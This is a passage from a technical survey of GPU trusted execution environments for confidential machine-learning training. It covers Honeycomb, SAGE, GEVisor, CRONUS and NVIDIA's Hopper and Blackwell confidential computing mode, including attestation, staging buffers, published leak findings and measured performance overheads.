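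Mai and colleagues illustrate the check with a kernel that fills an array with one value. A GPU runs a kernel as many parallel threads, grouped into blocks. Here there are 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread computes a position, which is its block number times 256 plus its own number within the block, and writes a four-byte value there. The validator reasons as follows:

1. Block numbers run from 0 to 127 and thread numbers from 0 to 255.
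2. The largest position is therefore 127 × 256 + 255 = 32,767.
3. The last write begins 4 × 32,767 = 131,068 bytes after the start of the array and ends at byte 131,072.
4. If the array starts at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region, every write stays inside the region.

The condition in step 4 and the numbers of blocks and threads are preconditions, which the developer supplies with the kernel. The real values are not available to the validator at load time, so Honeycomb checks them against the preconditions at every launch. It would refuse to launch this kernel with 256 blocks, because the proof covers only 128.

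The method works when each address is a sum of loop counters, each multiplied by a constant, plus a fixed offset, as in matrix multiplication. The analysis is sound, so an access the validator has proved safe is safe in every run.

Some memory accesses are safe, but the validator cannot prove it. In a[b[i]], for example, the program reads a number from array b and uses it as a position in array a. The validator doesn't track the contents of b, so it cannot prove that the position falls within a. The developer has to add code that checks the position at run time, before the access.

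Guardian, by Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024), relies more on run-time checks than Honeycomb does. It adds bounds checks to kernels written in PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate assembly language, so that several customers can share a GPU. Proving in advance that memory accesses are within bounds takes more preparation but adds no instructions to the kernel. *gpu_ext* (2025) also analyses GPU code before it runs, but does so to let developers add small policy programs to the GPU's system software. It trusts the driver and the compiler, which Honeycomb tries to avoid trusting.

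### Two monitors around the driver

The validator protects applications from one another's kernels but not from a hostile driver. Honeycomb therefore adds two security monitors, small programs that intercept requests and block unsafe ones.

One monitor runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP provides several privilege levels within a virtual machine, and the monitor runs at a higher level than the guest operating system. The monitor runs the validator when an application loads a kernel and checks the preconditions when the application launches the kernel. It is the only software in the virtual machine that can write to the GPU's command queue.

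The other monitor is a small hypervisor that runs in a separate virtual machine, underneath a copy of Linux and the GPU driver. The driver still starts the GPU and allocates its memory, but the monitor inspects everything the driver sends to the GPU. Like Graviton's command processor, the monitor records which application owns each page of GPU memory and blocks any mapping that would give the page to another application.

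This monitor also makes the driver follow the correct sequence when starting the GPU. Mai and colleagues found no public specification for this sequence, so they recorded a normal start-up and read the driver's source code to work out which steps were allowed. In the process they found five security bugs in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed.

Data that crosses PCIe still needs encryption. A trusted kernel on the GPU encrypts and decrypts it with AES-GCM, and Honeycomb doesn't let applications copy data to or from the host in any other way. The card has no built-in key for this, so it generates randomness from the timing of its own memory reads. The GPU and CPU then establish a shared key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a public channel.

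### Sharing GPU memory without encryption

Suppose one company's program prepares data on the GPU and another company's program trains on it. In earlier GPU TEEs, each program has exclusive use of its GPU memory, so the data has to leave the GPU encrypted, pass through host memory, and return.

Honeycomb places a buffer in both the sender's protected region and the receiver's read-only region. The sender calls a trusted Honeycomb function to copy its data into the buffer. The sender's kernels cannot access the buffer, and the receiver's kernels can only read it. Because the validator has checked every kernel on the GPU, the data can stay in plaintext.

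The copies ran at up to 233 GB per second, compared with about 0.4 GB per second through an encrypted buffer in host memory. In a two-program image pipeline, the time per frame fell from 18.6 milliseconds to 0.68. Training on one application's data gains less from the faster copies because the data usually crosses PCIe only once per step.

### Language models at almost no cost

Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications. Nineteen came from SpecACCEL, a set of scientific computing benchmarks. The others were an image classifier, an edge detector and two language models. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on an ordinary system.

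The BERT test measured inference, a single prediction by a 110-million-weight model, and took 2% longer. The NanoGPT test measured training and showed no slowdown. It fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model, on a small collection of Shakespeare's text, using nearly all of the card's 16 GB of memory. The evidence on training comes from this one short fine-tuning job on one GPU.

Matrix multiplication takes most of the running time in both models, and the validator approved those kernels without run-time checks, so the GPU ran the same code as before. Validating all the NanoGPT kernels took 162 milliseconds, and an application needs to do it only once, when it loads them.

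The 0% figure may understate the slowdown from the checks, because Honeycomb used its own driver, which is generally faster than AMD's. An empty kernel took 25 microseconds to launch instead of 13, and encryption reduced the top speed of round-trip copies from 10.6 GB per second to 2.2. These slowdowns matter for programs that run many short kernels or copy data often. A graph search that copied 400 bytes 108,000 times ran 42% slower with encrypted transfers.

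### What happens to a rejected kernel

A kernel that fails validation cannot run until someone changes it, even if it is harmless. Nine of the SpecACCEL programs needed run-time checks for indirect accesses such as a[b[i]]. In a molecular simulation, one check inside a loop caused most of a 19% slowdown, and moving it to the outer loop removed its overhead.

Other kernels failed validation because of compiler optimisations. In one program, the compiler had replaced −1 − x with a single instruction that flips every bit of x. The validator could not interpret this instruction, so the team rewrote the source code. For some kernels in the image classifier, they extended the validator to recognise the instruction patterns that the compiler produces for division. This worked because the compiler's output was stable, but a new compiler version might require more patterns.

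A stronger analysis would reject fewer kernels, but customers would have to trust more code. Z3, a widely used theorem prover, has about 525,000 lines, compared with 12,000 in the validator.

Neural networks are a favourable case because their kernels mostly come from standard libraries. NanoGPT needed 44 run-time checks, all in sorting kernels that took less than 0.02% of the running time. It also needed 1,529 preconditions, though a script could write the repetitive ones. Getting PyTorch to load the validated kernels was harder, and the team eventually modified the software that loads kernels instead. A customer using kernels from a closed library would have more trouble because it could not add checks to the source code.

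Validation also doesn't check whether a kernel does the right arithmetic. A hostile compiler could produce a matrix multiplication that stays within its memory but returns false gradients. A customer who wants integrity in training therefore still has to trust the compiler or check the results another way.

### What the customer still trusts

Honeycomb has about 82,000 lines of trusted code, including about 51,000 in the Rust programming language's runtime. The relevant parts of Linux and AMD's driver have 1.5 million lines, which is the basis for the claim that Honeycomb's trusted computing base is 18 times smaller. Honeycomb's count leaves out the guest operating system in the customer's own virtual machine. That system manages the application's memory on the CPU side, so it could read the data there.

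The customer also trusts AMD's CPU, the GPU, and the firmware on both. The GPU checks the signature on its firmware, but the firmware could still have bugs. Like Graviton, Honeycomb leaves GPU memory unencrypted and relies on the GPU's package to keep probes out. But the RX6900XT's memory chips sit on the circuit board next to the processor, where a probe could reach them more easily.

The CPU also needs a trusted path to the card, and Honeycomb assumes customers know which slot the card occupies. Mai and colleagues rely on SEV-TIO, AMD's extension for connecting devices securely to confidential virtual machines. Without it, the monitor must take control of the PCIe settings before any untrusted software starts, which adds the boot firmware to the trusted computing base. The server then also needs tamper detection to stop physical attacks.

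The prototype lacked full protection because the virtual machine containing the second monitor and the driver ran without SEV-SNP. The team had trouble passing the GPU into a confidential virtual machine. As a result, the host could have tampered with that monitor, and the measured times leave out any slowdown SEV-SNP would have caused there. The threat model excluded side channels, including the kernel timing that Telekine hides.

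### SAGE: timing the GPU to identify its code

Honeycomb controls the software around the GPU. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) tried to establish what was running on the GPU itself, an NVIDIA A100, without any secret key in the hardware. They point out that attackers have extracted such keys before.

SAGE uses an SGX enclave on the same machine as the verifier:

1. The enclave loads a checking program onto the GPU and sends it random numbers as a challenge.
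2. The program computes a checksum of its own code, in an order that depends on the challenge.
3. The enclave computes the same checksum and measures how long the GPU took to answer.
4. If the answer is correct and on time, the enclave concludes that the GPU is running the genuine program and nothing else.
5. The GPU and the enclave agree on an encryption key, and the program then loads and launches the customer's kernels.

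An attacker who altered the program would need extra time to execute the instructions that fake the checksum. The program therefore has to be as fast as possible and keep the whole GPU busy, or the attacker could run those instructions without taking longer. Ivanov and colleagues wrote the program in machine code, and it ran about 230% faster than the version NVIDIA's assembler produced.

The genuine program took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the enclave rejected any answer that took longer than 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single instruction that did nothing raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, only 0.2 milliseconds over the limit. A GPU running the genuine program would fail the test about once in 200 attempts and have to try again.

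That version lacked a defence against one attack, in which the GPU runs altered code while computing the checksum of an intact copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. On the A100 this left the GPU at 75% of its peak speed, with spare capacity that an attacker could use. Extra computation brought it back to 100%, but the CPU in the SGX machine then needed 39 minutes to calculate the expected answer. Ivanov and colleagues considered this impractical and suggested that GPU makers, who know the hardware better, could solve the problem.

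After the check, SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that took longer than about 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption. The neural network in the test had only two layers, and the team left support for libraries such as TensorFlow to later work.

SAGE's main assumption is that the customer knows exactly which GPU is in the machine and how fast it runs, because a faster GPU could run altered code and still answer on time. SAGE therefore protects against remote attackers who have taken over the software, but not against a cloud provider that might swap the hardware. NVIDIA's H100 instead identifies itself in a signed report. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using both methods, so that the attestation holds as long as either one is sound.

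### GEVisor and CRONUS

*Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes a small hypervisor, GEVisor, that protects the connection between an SGX enclave and an ordinary NVIDIA GPU. The operating system can normally access the buffers through which an enclave sends commands and data to a GPU. GEVisor blocks access to these buffers from every CPU core except the one running the enclave. It also tracks which enclave owns which GPU memory, so that a hostile driver cannot reassign it.

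GEVisor has only about 3,800 lines of code, few enough for automated tools to check the design and most of the implementation against a formal statement of its security. Wu and colleagues checked by hand the loops that one tool could not handle. GEVisor saves time by leaving data on PCIe unencrypted, so someone with a probe on the link can read it. Wu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model and trust the system's firmware.

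The reported overhead is 13.1% for predictions by nine image classifiers, measured against a baseline that already ran the GPU software inside an enclave. The published times are about 55% longer on average than with unmodified GPU software. The team tested one GPU and did no training.

*CRONUS*, an earlier design by Jiang, Qi and colleagues from 2022, keeps the driver inside the TEE. It uses Arm TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure world. Each GPU or other accelerator has its own partition in the secure world, with a small operating system and driver. A customer trusts only the partitions that its job uses, and a crash in one doesn't bring down the others.

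A training program is split into a CPU enclave and a GPU enclave. Switching between them for every GPU command would be slow, so the CPU enclave writes its commands to a queue in shared protected memory and continues without waiting. The GPU enclave works through the queue in order. The normal operating system cannot read or reorder the commands, and they need no encryption.

Training four image classifiers with PyTorch took less than 0.8% longer on CRONUS than on an unprotected system, while an imitation of HIX, which encrypts its messages, added about 5.3%. It also trained one small network on up to four GPUs, which exchanged data directly over PCIe. No commercial Arm chip had the necessary features at the time, so Jiang and colleagues ran an emulated Arm processor on an Intel server with real NVIDIA GPUs. The emulated CPU was much slower than a real one, so these percentages are only a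 rough guide.

Honeycomb's main assumptions are that TrustZone works as intended and that nobody attacks the machine physically. The customer also has to trust a GPU driver, which the team cut from about 195,000 lines to 53,000.

| | Honeycomb | SAGE | GEVisor | CRONUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in the tests | AMD RX6900XT | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA GTX TITAN Black | NVIDIA GTX 2080 |
| CPU protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX | Arm TrustZone, emulated |
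| Customer trusts the GPU driver | No | No | No | Yes |
| Protects data from a probe on PCIe | Yes | Only if the user adds encryption | No | No |
| Neural network training tested | Fine-tuning GPT-2 | None reported | None | Four image classifiers |

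## NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, 2023 to 2026

NVIDIA became the first company to sell a GPU TEE. It could change its own chips, whereas Honeycomb and SAGE had to work with existing GPUs. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre GPU, has a confidential computing mode that the machine's operator can switch on. NVIDIA released the software for early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024 (NVIDIA, 2024).

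The idea grew out of film playback. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a protected region of memory for decoded video. Except for the secured display output, any part of the GPU that read from this region could then write only to that region. The H100 applies a similar rule to computation.

The mode also requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, under Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The NVIDIA driver runs inside that virtual machine, much as HIX's driver ran in an enclave.

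### From reset to a shared secret

The operator turns the mode on by changing a setting stored beside the GPU, which takes effect at the next GPU reset. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) outlines the start-up that follows. NVIDIA publishes little more about this process, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed further details by observing an H100 as it started.

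The GPU starts with secure boot, in which each piece of firmware runs only after an already trusted component has checked NVIDIA's signature on it. Code built permanently into the chip checks the firmware of a small security processor. The driver then sends the GPU two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's memory and other resources. The security processor checks the first image, which then checks the second.

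The driver and the GSP now set up an encrypted session. They agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, as Honeycomb does, and derive 44 keys from it:

- Six protect messages to and from the GSP.
- Six protect commands and data sent to another security processor, called SEC2.
- The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in bulk. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions, and separate keys for the driver and for ordinary programs.

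A firewall blocks the host's access over PCIe to the GPU's protected memory and hides most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 16 MB of the main register range, four bytes at a time. About 333,000 of the 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error with the mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. No public document explains what all of the registers that remain visible do, and Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to explain why they are still exposed.

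The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which attackers have used to recover neural network designs. A developer version of the mode turns them back on so that programmers can tune their code. Attestation reveals this setting, so a customer who checks can tell if an operator is using it.

### The fused key and the attestation report

An encrypted session shows only that some device completed the exchange. To show that the device is a real NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

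A program called the verifier, which can run inside the confidential virtual machine, checks the GPU as follows:

1. It collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key, through the identity key, to NVIDIA's root certificate. Some come from the driver, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
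3. It sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and a set of up to 64 measurements, signed with the attestation key.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for them. NVIDIA signs these too, and the verifier checks the signature.
5. It compares each measurement with the reference values. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

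The driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software can do this after a successful check, but according to NVIDIA (2025), users can also do it by hand. The mode supports attestation but does not enforce it, and a customer who skips the check gets no warning.

A customer outside the data centre needs evidence about the CPU as well as the GPU. NVIDIA describes a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, and the customer releases its keys only after both pass. The GPU's report can be trusted only if the CPU's measurements can, because an attacker who could fake the virtual machine could pass on a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere.

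### A training batch in the staging buffer

Under TDX and SEV-SNP, a device cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. Data for the GPU therefore goes through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, which is a piece of ordinary memory that the virtual machine shares with the outside. A training batch takes this route:

1. The training program decrypts the batch in private memory and asks CUDA to copy it to the GPU.
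2. CUDA encrypts the batch with AES-GCM on the CPU and writes the ciphertext and its tag to the staging buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag and decrypts the batch into the protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
4. CUDA sends the GPU a protected command to launch the training kernel.
5. The GPU's cores run the kernel on plaintext. Once they have used the protected region, the GPU blocks them from any memory outside it.
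6. When the program saves a checkpoint, a copy engine encrypts the weights with a different key, and CUDA decrypts them in the virtual machine. The program must then encrypt them again before writing them to disk.

The operator can read the staging buffer but finds only ciphertext, and message counters expose a replayed batch, as in Graviton.

The H100's copy engines have AES circuits that replace Graviton's decryption kernel. The CPU still encrypts in software, so it is the slower end of the transfer.

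### Why the GPU's memory holds plaintext

The firewall and the GPU's access rules control who can read the protected region, but the weights, gradients and batches inside it are in plaintext. According to *CloakLM*, this is because kernels read the weights on every pass through the network, and encrypting all that traffic would slow them too much.

NVIDIA relies on the H100's packaging to protect the memory connections. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package to probe them would probably destroy the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the mode does not protect against "sophisticated physical attacks".

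The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the GPU package. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, it encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory. Honeycomb's card had a similar layout but did not encrypt this traffic.

### Eight GPUs, then a rack

At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, too few to train a large model. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches that connect them, and attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches.

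Protected PCIe still encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs, but not NVLink traffic. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could therefore read the traffic. The reply confirmed this but noted that NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain. That difficulty is weak protection against a cloud operator, which owns the server and can take its time.

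Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but that month's release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU servers worked with full encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software now list two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, for multi-GPU use. All the GPUs in the server must go to one virtual machine, so a customer who wants more than one GPU has to take the whole server.

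Training on more than eight GPUs means sending data between servers. Network cards often read GPU memory directly for this, using GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list that feature as incompatible with confidential computing. Gradients bound for another server must instead go through the staging buffer into the virtual machine, which encrypts them again for the network.

The longer a job runs under one AES key, the more ciphertext an attacker can record and the better the chance of breaking the protection, so NVIDIA's software can replace keys during a job. But in August 2025 it could not do so in Protected PCIe or on Blackwell. In Protected PCIe, the application crashes if the message counters run out. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine, so a training job has to resume from a checkpoint.

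NVIDIA also plans to remove the staging buffer. Two industry standards, TDISP and IDE, let a virtual machine accept a device and give it read and write access to the virtual machine's private memory over a PCIe link that the hardware encrypts. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. Gu and colleagues note that driver version 590 still used staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026.

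The next generation, Vera Rubin, is meant to extend the TEE to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA, the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts traffic between GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices. Its CPU, Vera, supports confidential computing, unlike Grace, the NVIDIA CPU in the Blackwell racks. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance", but this is a manufacturer's claim about a new product.

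| | H100 and H200 | B200 and B300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest TEE | Eight GPUs in one server | Eight GPUs in one server | One rack |
| CPU that protects the virtual machine | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA Vera |
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted on a direct link |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |

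### *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*

Gu and colleagues published *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* in 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning systems conference MLSys in 2026. They mainly asked whether the mode protects everything that crosses PCIe. Because much of NVIDIA's software and nearly all of its firmware is closed-source, they added logging to the open-source drivers, substituted modified copies of libraries that the closed software calls, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator could. The tests used one H100 attached to a virtual machine with SEV-SNP.

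They found six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU | Message headers and queue positions |
| Small copies through the GSP | The driver's own data | Whether a copy is large or small, from its timing |
| Memory fault reports | Errors in GPU programs | When a new fault occurs |
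| Unified memory | Pages that move between CPU and GPU | The queue that sets up the encrypted channels |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | The commands, and the signals that they have finished |
| CUDA | Batches, weights, kernels and launch commands | Unknown |

The commands to the GSP leak the most information. The driver encrypts each command's content but leaves its header in plaintext, along with pointers that show which command comes next. To find the commands, an attacker has to search the virtual machine's shared memory for a table of 129 addresses, which is easy because the table's first entry is its own address. The attacker checks the start of each 4 KB page for a number that matches the page's location, then follows the other entries to the commands.

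The headers show how many pieces a command has, which can be enough to identify its type. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker could also change the pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. They did not report carrying out such an attack. The attacker could not forge a command's content without the key.

The timing leak appeared in measurements of 4,394 copies through the GSP. Copies of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of it went to sending the request, but copies of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. An observer could therefore tell large copies from small ones, but not determine their exact size. The driver uses this path for its own data, while the copy engines carry the training batches, so the leak reveals little about the training examples.

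SEC2 checks a signature on each memory-wiping command, so the host cannot alter the command. However, SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its signal that the wipe has finished reaches the driver unprotected. An operator could tamper with that signal, which matters because the wipe is meant to stop old data from reaching the next user of the memory.

The CUDA path matters most for training and is the one Gu and colleagues could examine least. They recorded CUDA fetching its keys and calling the encryption library OpenSSL. But CUDA prepares the launch commands in its own closed-source code, so they describe their account of how it protects those commands as speculation. Their results neither confirm nor rule out a leak in the CUDA path.

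Unlike Telekine, the mode also lets the operator see a batch's approximate size and when it crosses PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss side channels through performance counters and the server's management ports, but do not mention the timing of encrypted traffic.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not record a reply. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers, and either making the small copies take constant time or adding random delays. NVIDIA has since made one change to the wiping path, which has separate keys for signing and encrypting commands in newer drivers. The encryption key was still unused, which may mean that NVIDIA intends to encrypt the commands later.

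### Whom the customer trusts

The mode removes the cloud provider's hypervisor and host operating system from the trusted computing base. The customer still depends on several other parties:

- **NVIDIA as manufacturer.** NVIDIA puts the identity keys into the chips and issues the certificates. Anyone who obtained a genuine key could imitate a GPU.
- **NVIDIA's firmware and software.** Attestation shows that the firmware is what NVIDIA released. The reference values come from NVIDIA too, so a flaw in an official release passes every check.
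- **NVIDIA's attestation services.** Customers can run the verifier themselves, but it still asks NVIDIA for reference values and for news of revoked certificates.
- **Intel or AMD.** The virtual machine holds the batches and the keys for the GPU session, so an attacker who breaks into it does not need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies of security flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX.
- **Whoever administers the virtual machine.** Many clouds manage jobs with Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the virtual machine is genuine.
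- **Whoever houses the server.** The protection against physical attack stops at the GPU's package and, on Hopper, does not cover NVLink.

Schambach and colleagues propose a fix for the Kubernetes problem. A module in the virtual machine's operating system measures the training program itself, and a separate service, running in its own TEE, sends decryption keys only to a program with the expected measurement. They also disable the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory.

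### Where customers can use it

In 2026 NVIDIA named eleven cloud providers that were adopting its confidential computing: CoreWeave, Firmus, GMI Cloud, IBM Cloud, IREN, Lambda, Microsoft Azure, Nebius, Nscale, SpaceXAI and Vultr. "Adopting" can mean that a provider plans to offer it or already does, so customers have to ask each provider which GPUs it offers in this mode. In July, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, but this doesn't mean that any of them had switched on the confidential mode.

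NVIDIA's published Blackwell tests used Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights, but only to generate text. They do not show that anyone has trained a model of that size in confidential computing mode. Training would depend more heavily on features that NVIDIA finished last or had not finished by August 2025, such as encrypted NVLink, fast traffic between servers and replacing encryption keys during a long run.

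## The cost of encrypted training, measured 2024 to 2026

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode hardly slows the arithmetic of training, because kernels work on plaintext inside the GPU. Yang, Sonji and Jog timed a range of programs on an H100 at the University of Virginia for *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Kernels took 0.48% longer on average, except those that used unified memory, which slowed down 189-fold on average because the mode encrypts every page that moves between CPU and GPU.

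Encrypted training takes longer mainly because the CPU has to encrypt whatever it copies to the GPU, each kernel takes longer to launch, and GPUs take longer to exchange data with one another. The arithmetic itself accounts for less of the extra time. Published slowdowns range from under 10% to more than 80-fold, depending on the job and the measurement method.

### Copying data to the GPU

Asad and Grunseid, whose company Confidential.ai sells confidential computing, measured copy speeds on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. With protection on, large copies to one GPU reached about 10 GB per second. A separate test gave 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 without. Asad and Grunseid do not explain why the two protected figures differ.

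The bottleneck is a single CPU core. The driver encrypts all the traffic for one GPU in one session, which runs on one core, and a core of that CPU can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB per second. Using four threads was no faster than using one, and using sixteen cut the speed to 5.4 GB per second. Each GPU has its own session, so eight GPUs together can receive more data than one.

The speed also depends on the processor and on the type of host memory. Yang and colleagues reached only 3 GB per second on an older Intel CPU whose clock they fixed at 2.1 GHz. For fast copies, programmers normally use "pinned" memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can read it directly. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean found that protection cut the speed of pinned copies on a B300 from 55.7 GB per second to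 between 4 and 11. Copies using ordinary memory slowed only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, which made them faster than pinned copies.

Slow copies to the GPU matter little when a job does a lot of arithmetic per byte. A batch of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) is about 8 MB and would reach the GPU in under a millisecond. Slow copies matter more for images, which are larger, and for networks that do very little work on each example. Wang, Rajat and colleagues (2024) measured three such cases at the University of Southern California in *Fastrack*.

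| Network | Unprotected time per batch | Protected time per batch | Slowdown left after Fastrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 35.8 ms | 39.5 ms | None |
| Two-tower network (recommendations) | 35.6 ms | 85.0 ms | 2.7% |
| GraphSAGE (graphs) | 8.7 ms | 39.2 ms | 24.2% |

The team could not take timings inside NVIDIA's protocol, so they built an imitation of it and measured the protected times there. For ResNet-50, a protected copy took 3.96 milliseconds, compared with 0.31 without protection. The CPU's encryption took 2.44 milliseconds of that, and the GPU's check of the authentication tag took 1.13.

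Fastrack removes most of this delay with three changes:

- The customer encrypts the data set with a key that the GPU also holds. The confidential virtual machine can then forward the ciphertext without decrypting and re-encrypting it. The GPU also does the image preparation that the CPU used to do, so compressed images cross PCIe, at about a fifth of the size.
- Each example carries 16 tags instead of one, so the GPU can check 16 pieces at the same time. A serial number in each piece exposes any reordering.
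- The GPU does most of the decryption work while the data is still arriving. It also starts training before it has finished checking the tags, and discards the gradients if a check fails.

Wang and colleagues wrote Fastrack with their own GPU kernels, and Yang and colleagues say it is unclear how to fit such changes into NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. Security may also suffer if the customer encrypts each example only once, because the same ciphertext then crosses PCIe on every pass through the data. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) warn that reusing ciphertext lets an attacker recognise repeated data and could allow replay attacks.

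Copying becomes a much bigger problem when a model does not fit in GPU memory. Tan and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Northeastern University, fine-tuned two language models with LoRA on one H100, using batches so large that the program had to keep moving weights between GPU and host memory. Confidential computing cut training speed by 14.0% for the model with 13 billion weights and by 36.2% for the one with 30 billion.

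PipeLLM reduces this loss by encrypting weights before the GPU needs them. It can predict which weights come next because the program works through the layers in order. A wrong prediction can cause a mismatch, because the encryption of each message depends on a counter that the CPU and GPU both keep. If PipeLLM has encrypted a message for position 3 and the counter is at 2, it sends a one-byte dummy message to move the counter forward. The loss stayed below 19.6% in all the offloading tests, which included fine-tuning. The dummy messages show the operator that the program is moving data in and out of GPU memory. Tan and colleagues leave the consequences of this leak to later research.

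Loading a model is slower for the same reason. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured this for language models of 16 to 27 GB on an H100. On a server that kept switching between models, throughput was 45 to 70% higher without protection. But a training job loads its weights only at the start and after a crash. At 10 GB per second, 140 GB of weights would take 14 seconds to load, which hardly matters in a run that lasts for days.

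### Launching kernels

On the B200 that Asad and Grunseid tested, launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Waiting for a kernel to finish took no longer with protection. When all eight GPUs were in one confidential virtual machine, a launch took about 31 microseconds.

Verma and Drean found a similar increase on a B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. They work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside TEEs for its customers. The overhead doubled when they went from one Blackwell GPU to several. Hopper GPUs showed no such jump, and Verma and Drean could not explain the difference.

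The studies also disagree about what makes a launch slow. Asad and Grunseid blame the encrypted command path to the GPU System Processor, while Verma and Drean found that setup before encryption took most of the time. Yang and colleagues' trace of a launch on an H100 fits the setup explanation better, since it shows the confidential virtual machine calling the hypervisor, partly to set up a staging buffer.

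Asad and Grunseid propose estimating the cost as the number of kernel launches times 12 microseconds. They tested this formula with a program that imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight users. Each step launches 181 kernels (five matrix multiplications for each of 36 layers and one at the end) and then copies the result to the CPU.

The formula predicts about 2.2 milliseconds of extra time (181 × 12 microseconds), but the measured step time rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2.64 to 6.36.

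The formula leaves out the overlap between launching and computing. Without protection, the CPU queues kernels while the GPU runs earlier ones. A kernel in this program ran for about 14 microseconds and a launch took 3.45, so the GPU rarely had to wait. The same 181 kernels took 2.50 milliseconds when the program recorded them in advance and started them all with one command. Launching them separately added only 0.14 milliseconds, although the launches took 0.62 milliseconds in total.

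With protection, a launch takes longer than the kernel it starts, so the overlap between launching and computing can disappear. Without any overlap, the step would take 2.50 milliseconds of computing plus 181 × 15.7 microseconds of launching, or 5.34 milliseconds. That is 2.7 milliseconds more than the unprotected step and closer to the measurement, but still 1.0 millisecond short of it.

The copy back to the CPU cannot account for that gap, because the recorded version also made the copy and slowed down by only 0.09 milliseconds. A launch may take longer for a real matrix multiplication than for the kernel that Asad and Grunseid used to measure launches, and they describe their figure of 12 microseconds as a minimum. Kernels may also wait longer between launch and start. Yang and colleagues found that this wait was 2.3 times as long on an H100 with protection as without it.

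Recording the kernels in advance, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, removes nearly all of the launch overhead. The recorded step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection, 4% more than without it.

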